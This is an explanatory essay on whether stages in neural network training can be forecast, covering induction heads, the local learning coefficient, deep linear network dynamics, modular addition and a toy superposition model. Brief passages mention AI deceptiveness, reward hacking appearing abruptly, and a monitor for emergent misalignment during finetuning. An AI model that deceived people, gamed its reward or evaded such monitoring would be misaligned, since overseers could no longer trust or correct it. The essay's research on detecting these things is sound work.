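# Whether the developmental stages of neural network training can be forecast or only detected afterward

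## What a stage of training is, and what would count as forecasting one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the procedure that sets them. Some of the network's abilities are missing for thousands of training steps and then form within a few hundred. A stage is a stretch of training in which one identifiable structure or behaviour forms. The idea that networks develop in stages goes back decades, as Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Researchers have become fairly good at finding stages once a run is over, but it is much less clear whether anyone can predict when a stage will come and what will form during it.

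### Training, loss and checkpoints

Four things define a training run, on the list that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*: the architecture (how the network chains simple operations together), the data, a loss and a learning rule. The loss is a single number for how badly the network does on the data. The learning rule, in its plainest form, is

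θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the parameters after t steps, L for the loss, and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training starts from random parameters and repeats this step many thousands of times, usually computing the gradient on a new batch of examples each time.

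An experimenter can record every parameter, gradient and loss value during training, but the outcome is still hard to predict. Simon and colleagues think this is because the parameters influence one another and the results depend in subtle ways on the settings and on data that nobody knows how to describe simply.

The loss curve plots loss against the number of training steps. In some small networks it has long plateaus and sudden drops. In a large language model it looks mostly smooth, because it averages over many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) remark in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the arrival of an ability such as arithmetic would be microscopic on that curve. So researchers also save checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at chosen steps, and later test them for whatever they want to study.

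### An example: the induction head

The best-known stage in language models is the formation of induction heads. Current language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads that let the model use earlier tokens to predict the next one. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains the name "Marta Kowalski" and "Marta" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Kowalski". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each token what the preceding token was. The induction head then searches the text for a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and copies it. Because the induction head uses the other head's output, an ordinary transformer with a single layer cannot form the pair.

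Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training using saved snapshots. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a rough gauge of how well it uses earlier text. Early in training the gap was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). It rose to roughly 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. In the large models, these changes were complete within the first one or two per cent of training.

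The fast change is a transition, and during the plateau before it the network may already be using a partial solution. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on artificial sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. The models began by treating all symbols as equally likely. They then learned to predict from how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence, which is better but still wrong, before rapidly switching to the correct rule, which is based on pairs of symbols. The researchers also found evidence that the availability of the simpler solution delayed the correct one.

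The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a transition. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, examined five models from Pythia, a public family of language models. He found induction practically absent after 1.07 billion tokens and well developed at the next checkpoint he tested, at about 2.1 billion, so the change happened somewhere in between. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained their own models and saved 30 checkpoints from each, packed closely at the start of the run. They then fitted a line with bends in it to the induction score and took the first bend as the moment of emergence. This is a sensible convention, but a different one would move the date a little.

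Researchers often use the term "phase transition" loosely when describing training. Physicists define phase transitions for systems of very many particles, but a single training run is more like the path of one particle. The research proposal *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023) acknowledges this difficulty.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can find a stage through behaviour only if they have thought to test for that behaviour. They do not need such a test to find one with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes the shape of the loss around the current parameters. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics.

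Take a setting of the parameters at the bottom of a valley in the loss. Allow the loss to rise by a small amount ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings that stay within the allowance. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and it follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

with an additional logarithmic factor in some cases. The exponent λ is the LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate it with two losses that have only two parameters each. In the first, L = w₁² + w₂², the valley is a round bowl. The settings with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so λ = 1. In the second, L = w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero. The low-loss region is a cross that stretches out along both axes, its area shrinks only like ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. Make the allowance ten thousand times smaller and the disc loses all but a ten-thousandth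 of its area, while the cross still keeps a tenth.

A solution with a low λ is therefore simple in the sense that many different settings do almost equally well. Lau and colleagues also read λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error, which is one bit for the bowl and a quarter of a bit for the cross. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), λ equals d/2 if the data determine all d of a network's parameters, and each direction that the data leave free lowers it. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at successive checkpoints and used the flat places in the resulting curve to divide training into stages.

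### When, and what

A forecast of a transition has to include both when it will happen and what structure or behaviour it will bring. Work on one of these questions often takes the other for granted. For example, the architecture is enough to rule out induction heads in an ordinary one-layer transformer, but not to predict when they will form in a deeper one. The LLC can detect that the geometry around the parameters is changing, but, as *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* acknowledges, it cannot by itself identify which computation has changed.

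Most successful work on timing also depends on an earlier discovery. Predicting when induction heads will appear requires already knowing what induction heads are. Howe limits his claim to named abilities with a known precursor inside the network, and he grants that most capabilities of concern have none. This limits how much reassurance a good forecast of timing can give.

Whether stages can be forecast matters especially to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* grew out of a 2023 meeting between alignment researchers and singular learning theorists. It proposed studying networks one transition at a time. In its ideal scenario, developers would prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities such as deceptiveness from forming, or would abort training when they detected the change. Aborting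 a run requires only prompt detection, but preventing a structure from forming requires some warning and an idea of what is coming. Olsson and colleagues worried that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the score its training rewards, could appear just as abruptly. Research has so far leaned towards understanding development. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes developmental interpretability as characterising how models learn and covers the forecasting of model behaviours under a separate heading.

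An ability can appear suddenly as one network trains, or as developers compare finished networks of increasing size. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, asks that any claim about emergence name the quantity that varies, the set of questions and the method of scoring. For example, induction heads form abruptly during training, but once a model has the two layers they require, no comparable change occurs as size increases. Olsson and colleagues found much the same 0.4 nats in models of many different sizes, and Aoyama and colleagues found that size had no significant effect on when the heads formed. Success at forecasting what a larger model will do is therefore little evidence that one can forecast what the present run will do at a later step, or the reverse.

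The scoring method can make gradual improvement look sudden, whether performance is plotted against model size or training steps. Suppose a skill grows smoothly, in proportion to the logarithm of either one, but the test awards a pass only above some threshold. The score will jump from 0 to 1 even though the skill did not. Zhao recommends looking at a continuous score before believing in a transition, which is easy to do and worth doing before trying to predict one.

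### Four grades of foreknowledge

Claims to foresee a transition differ in how much the forecaster had to know first.

The most demanding grade of forecast is made before the run, using only the data, the architecture and the training settings. Any constants in it come from theory. Such a forecast is possible where mathematicians can solve the equations of training. Simon and colleagues include deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers with no nonlinear operation between them, among these cases.

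A forecast fitted on other runs can look very similar. Aoyama and colleagues predict the number of steps until induction heads form from two settings, the batch size and the context size (how much text the model takes in at once). Anyone can evaluate their formula before a new run begins. But they estimated its constants by regression on models that had already gone through the transition, so the formula summarizes those runs and needs checking under conditions they didn't cover.

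An early warning is a measurable signal in the run itself that changes before the behaviour does. The number of steps between the two changes is the lead time. In Howe's experiments the signal was the previous-token head, which an induction head requires. He trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different random starting points. They became able to continue repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, and the previous-token head crossed his alarm threshold a median of 975 steps earlier. He had to calibrate the alarm on earlier runs to predict when the ability would appear, so in practice this grade of forecast often depends on the previous one.

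The last category is detection afterward, which locates a transition by using checkpoints from before and after it. Examples are the snapshot studies of Olsson and colleagues and the stage divisions of Hoogland and colleagues. Detection cannot forecast a transition in the run being studied, but forecasting depends on it for data to fit formulas to and for a list of structures worth watching for.

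### Tests of a forecast

A forecast should be fixed before anyone knows the outcome, because a finished run offers hundreds of measurable signals and some are bound to have moved before the transition by chance. Howe reports that one signal in his own work seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed when he tested it on fresh runs under rules he had written down beforehand.

The second requirement is to test the rule on new runs, preferably under settings that played no part in building it. Howe froze his alarm rule for induction and tried it in two new settings. The predicted interval contained the true date in 10 of 10 runs on a wider model with less repetition in its data, and in 9 of 10 on a different artificial language. These results are good but small in scale. His own models had no more than two layers, he is a single author without an institutional affiliation, and the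 record that he set the rules before the tests is his own public log.

The errors to count are misses, where no alarm precedes a transition, and false alarms, where an alarm goes off in a run in which the ability never forms. Counting false alarms requires runs in which the ability cannot form, and researchers seldom have these. Howe made some by either removing all repetition from the data or giving the model only one layer, and his alarm went off in none of them. He then designed a language in which a previous-token head is useful even without induction, and the same alarm went off in all 10 runs where he had blocked induction. Easy negative examples can therefore make an alarm look more reliable than it is. Requiring a second, behavioural signal at the same moment brought the false alarms back to zero.

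A forecast should also be scored on its lead time. In the 30 runs, a simple threshold on the training loss ranked the models from earliest to latest as well as the previous-token head did, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for both, but its median lead was 50 steps. It detected the transition as it began, which Howe calls a nowcast. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a clearer case, a monitor that tracks language models during finetuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, to detect when misaligned behaviour passes a 6 per cent threshold. Over 24 runs in which both the alarm and the crossing occurred, the alarm came early in 4, at the crossing in 16 and late in 4, for a median lead of zero steps. Such a monitor may still be useful for stopping a run, but it forecasts very little.

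Finally, the forecast has to take less computation than the training it predicts. Because the learning rule is explicit, a second copy of the run, started a week earlier with the same data and random numbers, would show nearly everything in advance, but nobody would call that a forecast. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues does well by this standard, since it takes a line of arithmetic and they fitted it largely on small models. Calibrating an alarm on many runs is practical when the models have two layers and fit on one graphics card, as Howe's did. The developer of a very large model usually has only one run, with no companion runs in which the ability is blocked.

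## Linear and two-layer networks, where order and timing can be calculated

Forecasts made before the run, the most demanding of the four grades, exist for a handful of simple networks. The simplest is the deep linear network, whose layers are matrices of weights. A single matrix can compute whatever the whole stack computes, but training the stack is more complicated, and the loss falls in steps. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations behind this behaviour, and their solutions give the time of each drop.

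### Splitting the data into modes

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli later illustrated the mathematics with a concrete example in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). Their network receives one of four items (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and has to output its properties, such as whether it can move, fly or swim and whether it has bark or petals.

The calculation starts from the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, which records how strongly each item goes with each property. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties. A mode's singular value, s, measures how much of the data the mode accounts for. One mode here separates animals from plants by giving the canary and the salmon positive values and the two plants negative ones, and it links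 positive values to being able to move. Weaker modes separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree. In data that Saxe and colleagues generated from a branching family tree, broad distinctions had larger singular values than fine ones.

Modes are useful because the network learns each one independently under two conditions. The inputs must be whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equal in variance. The initial weights must also be aligned with the modes, so that each input pattern feeds its own direction in the hidden layer, and that direction feeds only the matching output pattern. Otherwise the modes interfere in the hidden layer.

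### From the learning rule to a date

Take a network with two weight matrices and a hidden layer between them. For one mode, let a be the strength of the connection from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength of the connection from there to the output pattern. The product u = ab is how much of the mode the network has learned so far. It starts near zero and should end at s, and the mode's contribution to the squared error is (s − ab)². With a small learning rate, gradient descent changes the two strengths according to

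τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here τ is one divided by the learning rate, and t counts passes through the training examples. Each strength grows at a rate proportional to the other, so while both are tiny, neither grows much. By the product rule, the rate of change of u is

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

The equations also keep a² − b² constant throughout training. If both strengths start close to zero, they therefore stay nearly equal, and a² + b² is nearly 2u. This leaves an equation in a single unknown:

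τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Biologists use the same equation for a population that multiplies until it runs out of food. Growth is slow at first because u is small, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again as u approaches s. Integrating from the initial value u₀ gives the time at which the mode reaches any chosen strength. For half strength, u = s/2, it is

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

For data with three modes whose singular values are 4, 2 and 1, and with u₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, the formula gives the following times.

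| Singular value s | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.45 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 1 |

The network learns 90% of the strongest mode before it learns 10% of the second. The periods in which it learns the second and third modes overlap slightly. The squared error starts at about 21, falls to about 5 and then to about 1, and eventually approaches zero. All these numbers can be calculated from the data and the settings.

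The calculation also shows what will form, because it gives the whole function that the network computes at each moment, including its mistakes. In the 2018 example, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly rises and then falls. Once the network has learned to tell animals from plants, it assigns the salmon some of the canary's properties, and it corrects this only when it learns the mode that separates birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones. A network with a single weight matrix never makes these temporary errors.

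The size of the hidden layer determines which modes the network can learn. With only two hidden units, the network in the table would learn just the modes of strength 4 and 2. The gradient also vanishes at other points, such as those where the network has learned a weaker pair of modes, but these are saddles, where the loss can still fall in some direction. A network that starts with small weights slows down near one saddle, leaves it as it learns the next mode, and then slows down near another. This pattern is usually called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

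### Why the curve has steps

It is natural to suppose that the steps come from the data, since the data have a few strong patterns and many weak ones. A comparison with a single weight matrix shows that this is not enough. There, as Saxe and colleagues show, the strength b of each mode simply closes the gap to its target:

τ db/dt = s − b

Starting from zero, it reaches half of s after 0.69τ, whatever s is. The modes with singular values 4, 2 and 1 would all be half learned at the same time, and the loss would fall smoothly, with no plateau. The loss falls in steps only when two or more layers have to grow together.

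The other ingredient is small initial weights. In the two-matrix network, a mode takes (τ/2s) ln 81 to go from 10 to 90 per cent, and u₀ does not appear in that expression. The wait beforehand does depend on u₀. If u₀ shrinks from 0.001 to 0.000001, the mode with s = 1 becomes half learned at 6.91 instead of 3.45, but the rise itself still takes 2.20. As the initial weights approach zero, the transition occupies a vanishing share of the time spent waiting for it. (The 2018 paper's sentence about this has the ratio upside down, but its equation for the learning curve gives the result stated here.)

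More layers make the steps sharper. For a network with D weight matrices that start equally strong, Saxe and colleagues derived

τ du/dt = D u^(2 − 2/D) (s − u)

which reduces to the earlier equation when D = 2. With four matrices, the factor that holds growth back at the start is u^1.5 instead of u. Integrating the equation with the same u₀ and learning rate as before puts the halfway times at 3.92, 7.81 and 15.5. The weakest mode therefore waits more than four times as long as in the two-matrix network, and then rises from 10 to 90 per cent in 1.80 instead of 2.20. Anyone watching the loss would see a long plateau followed by a sudden change, although the equation is the same smooth one throughout.

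### What the forecaster has to know

The formula requires the singular values of the data and the initial strength u₀, and it assumes that the modes are aligned from the start. Some of these requirements are harder to meet than others.

An error in u₀ has little effect on the predicted timing in a network with two matrices, because u₀ appears only inside a logarithm. An error of a factor of ten shifts the predicted time for the weakest mode in the table by 1.15, about a third. With four matrices, the wait is roughly proportional to 1/√u₀, so the same error changes the predicted time by a factor of about three. Depth therefore makes the transition more abrupt and its timing harder to predict. The predicted order of the modes stays the same, provided they all start equally strong.

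The singular values come from the training data, which usually contain noise. In *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) calculated how noise affects the forecast. They had a small "teacher" network generate the correct outputs, added random noise, and trained a larger "student" network on the result. Noise makes the teacher's modes look stronger than they are and hides the weak ones. In their setting, with half as many outputs as inputs and noise of unit size, a teacher mode of strength 3 produces a singular value of about 3.25 in a large dataset, and one of strength 1 produces about 1.73. Pure noise produces singular values of up to 1.71, and a teacher mode weaker than 0.84 cannot be detected.

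The student learns noise as it learns everything else, strongest modes first. The theory therefore predicts that test error will drop a few times early on, as the student learns the true modes, then rise when it starts learning the noise. In simulations of networks with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 50 outputs, starting from aligned weights, training and test errors matched the predictions very closely. So one can forecast when overfitting will begin as well as when the useful stages will occur. A mode just above the noise limit is harder to judge, because its singular value alone barely distinguishes it from one produced by chance in the sample.

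Ordinary training breaks the alignment assumption, because people don't normally compute the modes of the data first and set a network's initial weights to match them. Saxe and colleagues therefore also simulated networks with small random weights, using 32 input patterns, each linked to 1,000 features. The formula still approximated the learning curves reasonably well, though the random networks lagged behind its predictions. Lampinen and Ganguli found that this lag was slight with one hidden layer, and most noticeable late in training. It was much longer with three hidden layers, because the network's modes were still aligning with those of the data at about the time their strength began to rise. Stronger modes aligned sooner. In both cases, the lowest test error that the random networks reached matched the theory, even though they learned later than it predicted.

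Saxe and colleagues also found a sign of this problem in much deeper networks. They trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers, counting input and output, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When they aligned the initial weights and tuned the learning rate for each depth, training time levelled off as depth increased, but with random initial weights scaled in the usual way, it kept growing.

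Real training also uses small batches of examples, which makes each step partly random. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, added this randomness to the equations. They assumed whitened inputs, aligned modes and weight matrices of matching size in neighbouring layers. The network still learned the modes from strongest to weakest, but took longer to learn each one. A forecast based on the noise-free equation would therefore give the right order but place each mode too early. In experiments without alignment or matched layers, the main results held qualitatively.

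They also found a possible warning signal. The random fluctuations along a mode are greatest shortly before the network has fully learned it, and then die away if the training labels contain no noise. In their simulation of a network with four weight matrices, the fluctuations peaked while the mode was being learned, so the signal is closer to a nowcast than to an early warning. Measuring the fluctuations along a particular mode also requires knowing which direction in the network corresponds to it, which is easy in a linear network with a known teacher and hard elsewhere.

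Most useful networks are not linear. In the simulation with 32 patterns, Saxe and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden units had an S-shaped activation function. It followed the linear formula reasonably well, but they warn that this probably depends on the problem. They expected some agreement because such units behave almost linearly while the weights are small, so the formula should hold early in training and fail later. Lampinen and Ganguli saw similar steps in networks with another common nonlinearity, but these networks began to overfit earlier than the linear theory predicts. They suggest that a nonlinear network can fit patterns of noise by using a strong mode it has already learned.

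### Dormant neurons and sudden drops

A theory for nonlinear networks cannot rely on modes that evolve independently throughout training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes training as two alternating processes, one during the plateaus and one during the drops. The theory covers networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights and whose hidden neurons output zero when their input is zero.

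At the start, every neuron is dormant. Its weights are so small that its output has practically no effect on what the network computes. The part of the correct answer that the network does not yet produce is called the residual:

r(x) = y(x) − f(x)

where y(x) is the correct output and f(x) the network's. Each dormant neuron has a utility U, the average over all inputs of the product of the neuron's output and the residual. Utility is high when the neuron responds in a way that would help to fill the gap.

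During a plateau, gradient descent turns a dormant neuron's weights towards a direction with higher utility and makes them larger at a rate that depends on the utility. While the weights are tiny, they turn at least as fast as they grow, relative to their size, so what the neuron detects can settle before the neuron affects the loss. Dormant neurons also do not interfere with each other, because none of them changes the residual.

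The plateau ends when the first neuron activates, meaning it grows to a size of about one. In the simplest kind of network, where a neuron's contribution is a product of two weights, its size grows exponentially at the rate 2U (for a learning rate of one), so it activates when the integral of 2U over time reaches ln(1/initial size). Neurons that start larger or align with a useful direction sooner activate first.

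In the second process, which then begins, the newly activated neuron and any others already active adjust together until they can reduce the loss no further. This produces the drop. The part of the target they don't fit becomes the new residual, which gives the remaining dormant neurons new utilities. Those neurons continue from the size and direction they had reached. The cycle repeats until no dormant neurons are left or the loss has reached a minimum. An active neuron can become dormant again if the adjustment drives its weights back to zero.

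The scheme predicts the order of the stages from which neuron activates first, their timing from accumulated utility, and the size of each drop in loss from how much the enlarged active group can reduce it. In a linear network, modes take the place of neurons, and the highest available utility is half the largest singular value not yet learned. With whitened inputs, a mode's activation time is ln(1/initial size) divided by its singular value. This agrees with the formula of Saxe and colleagues when the initial weights are extremely small.

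Kunin and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of network, and the strength of the result differs from one to the next.

| Network | What forms at each drop | Support for the predicted timing |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own pair of weights | A regression coefficient | Proof, as the initial weights approach zero |
| Fully connected linear network | A mode of the data | A conjectured formula that predicts the simulated curves well |
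| Transformer with attention only and no nonlinear units, trained on linear regression | The next strongest direction of variation in the inputs | A lower bound, plus numerical predictions close to simulation |
| Network with squared hidden units, trained on modular addition | A frequency | A lower bound, plus numerical predictions close to simulation |

The fully connected case extends the older theory to inputs that are not whitened, meaning they can be correlated and have different variances. In the transformer, each attention head acts as a neuron. The waiting time for a head contains a factor of 1/λ², where λ is the variance of the inputs in the direction the head will learn, so halving that variance quadruples the factor.

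No one has yet proved or disproved that the method agrees with gradient descent in general as the initial weights shrink. The method is also limited to networks with one hidden layer, and Kunin and colleagues say that extending it to deep networks may require ideas about how such networks divide into modules. They consider the method promising for problems in which the correct output depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, because the loss also falls in steps on those problems.

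### Modular addition

The test case for nonlinear networks is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must return the remainder of a + b after division by p. Researchers had already found that trained networks solve this task with waves, representing each number as an angle and adding the angles. It is also the standard task for studying grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on test data long after it has fitted its training data.

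Kunin and colleagues represented the number a by a fixed list of p values, the template, shifted cyclically by a places. Any template is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a coefficient that measures its strength. They calculated that a dormant neuron has the highest utility when its weights form a wave at the template's strongest frequency. After one group of neurons has learned that frequency, the utilities of the remaining neurons have the same form but without that frequency. Utility is then highest at the second strongest frequency, and the pattern repeats in descending order of strength.

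The theory gives the size of each drop as the squared coefficient divided by p. It also gives a lower bound on each wait, which includes a factor of one over the cube of the coefficient. In the experiment, p was 20 and the template had three waves, with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula predicts drops of 5, 1.25 and about 0.31, and the cubic factor is eight times larger for each successive wave. The waits do not all grow eightfold, because dormant neurons keep some of the growth they made during earlier plateaus. A network of 18 hidden neurons learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and a numerical run of the theory from the same initial weights closely followed the actual curves.

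This is a strong result about what will form. Earlier work found the waves by analyzing trained networks, whereas this derivation obtains them from the task and the learning rule. It simplifies one step by assuming that a whole group of neurons activates together, and at least six neurons are needed to represent a frequency as well as possible.

Most earlier work on this task, however, used a template with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Such a template contains every frequency equally, so ranking frequencies by their coefficients cannot predict which ones the network learns first. That order must then depend on the random initial weights. The network in the experiment also trained on all 400 possible pairs of numbers, leaving none for testing. The result therefore concerns the order in which the network learns frequencies and does not by itself explain the delay in grokking.

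### Skills with known frequencies

The same equation can describe a network that learns a collection of separate skills. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Nam and other collaborators had published the year before. Each skill is a sparse parity task, in which the network sees a string of bits and has to decide whether the number of ones among a few particular bits is odd or even. It is not told which bits matter. The frequencies of the tasks in training follow a power law, so a few tasks are common and many are rare.

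Learning parity is awkward for a network, because no single bit says anything about the answer. The model leaves out this difficulty. It starts with a ready-made function g_k(x) that computes the correct parity for each skill k, and learns only how much weight to give it:

f(x) = Σ a_k b_k g_k(x)

As in the linear network, the weight is a product of two numbers that start small. Each skill therefore follows the same S-shaped curve, but its speed also depends on how often the skill occurs. If all skills start equally strong and have the same target strength, the time to half strength is inversely proportional to frequency, so a skill that appears a third as often as the most common one should take three times as long to reach half strength.

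Nam and colleagues compared this model with a two-layer network that has nonlinear units and no built-in skills. They calibrated the model on the first skill and used it to predict the others. It reproduced the successive rises of the later skills as training time increased. It also reproduced them as the amount of data or the number of parameters increased, although those results compare different networks and are not forecasts within a single run.

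This is a weaker forecast than the formula of Saxe and colleagues provides, because someone has to observe one transition to calibrate the model before predicting the others. The later predictions are still demanding, since the model has to match the spacing of those transitions without further adjustment. The calibration presumably accounts for the time a real network needs to find the relevant bits. This should work when the skills are equally difficult and differ only in frequency, as they do here. A parity over six bits would be harder to discover than one over three, and task frequency does not measure that difference.

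Nam and colleagues think the models agree because the network learns each skill well before the next, so the skills hardly interact and can be modelled separately. They take this as a reason to study simple layered models first, and to attribute a phenomenon to nonlinear units only when those models fail to explain it. The approach has clearly worked for predicting the timing of steps, but it is less useful for predicting which skills a network will acquire, because the modeller supplies the list of skills.

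### What the forecasts take as given

In these networks, the order and timing of the stages can be calculated before training, and in the linear case this takes one matrix calculation. With whitened inputs and enough hidden units, the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs is exactly the function that the trained network will compute, so a forecaster who has found the matrix's modes has already solved the task. The calculation is still useful because it also shows which parts of the solution the network will learn first and how long the others will take.

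Alternating Gradient Flows requires similar knowledge, because utility depends on the residual, and computing the residual requires the correct output for every kind of input. When the mathematics has a simple solution, as with the modes of a linear network or the frequencies in modular addition, a forecaster can determine the order directly from the data. Otherwise, the forecaster must simulate the dormant and active neurons from the actual initial weights, which resembles running a simplified copy of the training.

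A language model's training text has no comparable list of modes, frequencies or skills that a forecaster could put in order. The loss curve may not help to find one. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that loss curves in practice often show no steps, and that their theory may apply only in particular conditions. They also point to work suggesting that the smooth improvement of large models could be the sum of many small transitions. If so, each transition might well follow equations like the ones above, but predicting when a particular one will happen would still require identifying the structure in the data that drives it and measuring how strong that structure is.

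## A toy model of superposition and the forecast of singular learning theory

The formulas for linear networks depend on modes that the network learns separately, and most networks have no such modes. Singular learning theory instead starts from a list of possible solutions, each with its loss and local learning coefficient (LLC), and gives the amount of data at which one solution should replace another. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this calculation in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network small enough that they could list the solutions by hand.

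### Six features in a plane

The network is an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced this one in 2022 to study superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Chen and colleagues mostly used a version with six inputs and a hidden layer of only two numbers. It computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

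Here W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, so six arrows show the whole matrix.

Each training example has one active feature, picked at random, with a strength μ between 0 and 1. If feature i is active, output j is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). The dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is positive when two arrows point in similar directions, so each feature leaks into the outputs of its neighbours. Four arrows at right angles avoid this leakage, so the network reproduces four features perfectly and does not represent the other two, for an average squared error of 0.111.

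A regular pentagon stores five features. Its neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and a bias of −0.28 on each output removes most of the leakage. A feature at full strength comes out as 1.09 and adds 0.14 to each neighbour. A regular hexagon stores all six features but leaks more. Its arrows are longer, the bias is −0.62, and a feature at full strength comes out as 1.13 and adds 0.25 to each neighbour.

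These polygons are critical points, where the gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues could find them because only one feature is active at a time, so the loss has an explicit formula. Rotating the figure or relabelling the arrows leaves the loss unchanged, so they only had to search over lengths, angles and biases. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, and for six features they listed 18 families, including variants in which some outputs never switch on. They do not claim the list is complete, and for more than eight features they have only conjectures. This limits forecasting, because the theory can rank only solutions that someone has already found.

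The LLC (λ) of each of the two main polygons is half the number of parameter directions that the data fix. The network has 18 parameters. Near the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so the data fix 17 directions and λ is 8.5. Near the pentagon, the unused sixth arrow (two parameters) and its bias can also vary freely, so the data fix 14 directions and λ is 7.

### The free energy formula

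Bayesian statistics does not follow one setting of the parameters through training. It starts with a prior φ(w), which assigns a plausibility to every setting w, and multiplies each by the probability that the setting gives to the data. The result is the posterior. After n examples, the posterior weight of a setting is proportional to e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w), where Lₙ is its average loss on those examples. The free energy of a region of settings is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight:

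F = −ln ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

The region with the lowest free energy therefore holds the largest share of the posterior.

For large n, the volume law that defines the LLC gives a much simpler expression. Suppose the best setting in a region has loss L. A setting whose loss is higher by ε has its weight reduced by a factor of e^(−nε), so only settings within about 1/n of the best one contribute much. By the volume law they fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

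F ≈ nL + λ ln n + constant

Sumio Watanabe, the statistician who founded singular learning theory, proved the exact version, which adds a ln ln n term for some solutions. The nL term measures fit, and the λ ln n term penalizes complexity.

Now compare a simple solution with one that fits better but has a higher λ. Write ΔL for the loss it saves and Δλ for the complexity it adds. If the constants are equal, the two free energies are equal when nΔL = Δλ ln n, or

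n / ln n = Δλ / ΔL

This n is the critical sample size. Below it the posterior puts more weight on the simple solution, and above it on the better-fitting one, because the advantage from lower loss grows in proportion to n while the penalty for complexity grows only logarithmically. Chen and colleagues call this switch a Bayesian phase transition. The formula also implies that the switches that reduce loss the most per unit of added complexity come first.

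### From five corners to six

The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and the hexagon 0.04819, so the hexagon's loss is 0.02055 lower per example, but its λ is 1.5 higher. The two effects balance when n/ln n equals 1.5/0.02055, or about 73, which gives n ≈ 445. With 100 examples, the hexagon's advantage in fit is 2.1 and its added complexity penalty is 6.9. With 1,000 examples, the advantage is 20.6 and the added penalty is 10.4.

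Chen and colleagues define the probability of an example as proportional to e^(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), so the loss in the free energy should be half the squared error. But the losses they list are the full squared error. Including the ½ halves ΔL, doubles the ratio to 146 and moves the switch to about 1,010 examples.

They also include one of the constants. Their prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes long arrows and large biases less plausible. The hexagon has more of both, and this adds 2.75 to its free energy relative to the pentagon's. The predicted switch then depends on both choices:

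| Terms included | Full squared error | Half the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fit and λ only | 445 | 1,010 |
| Fit, λ and the prior's constant | 601 | 1,317 |

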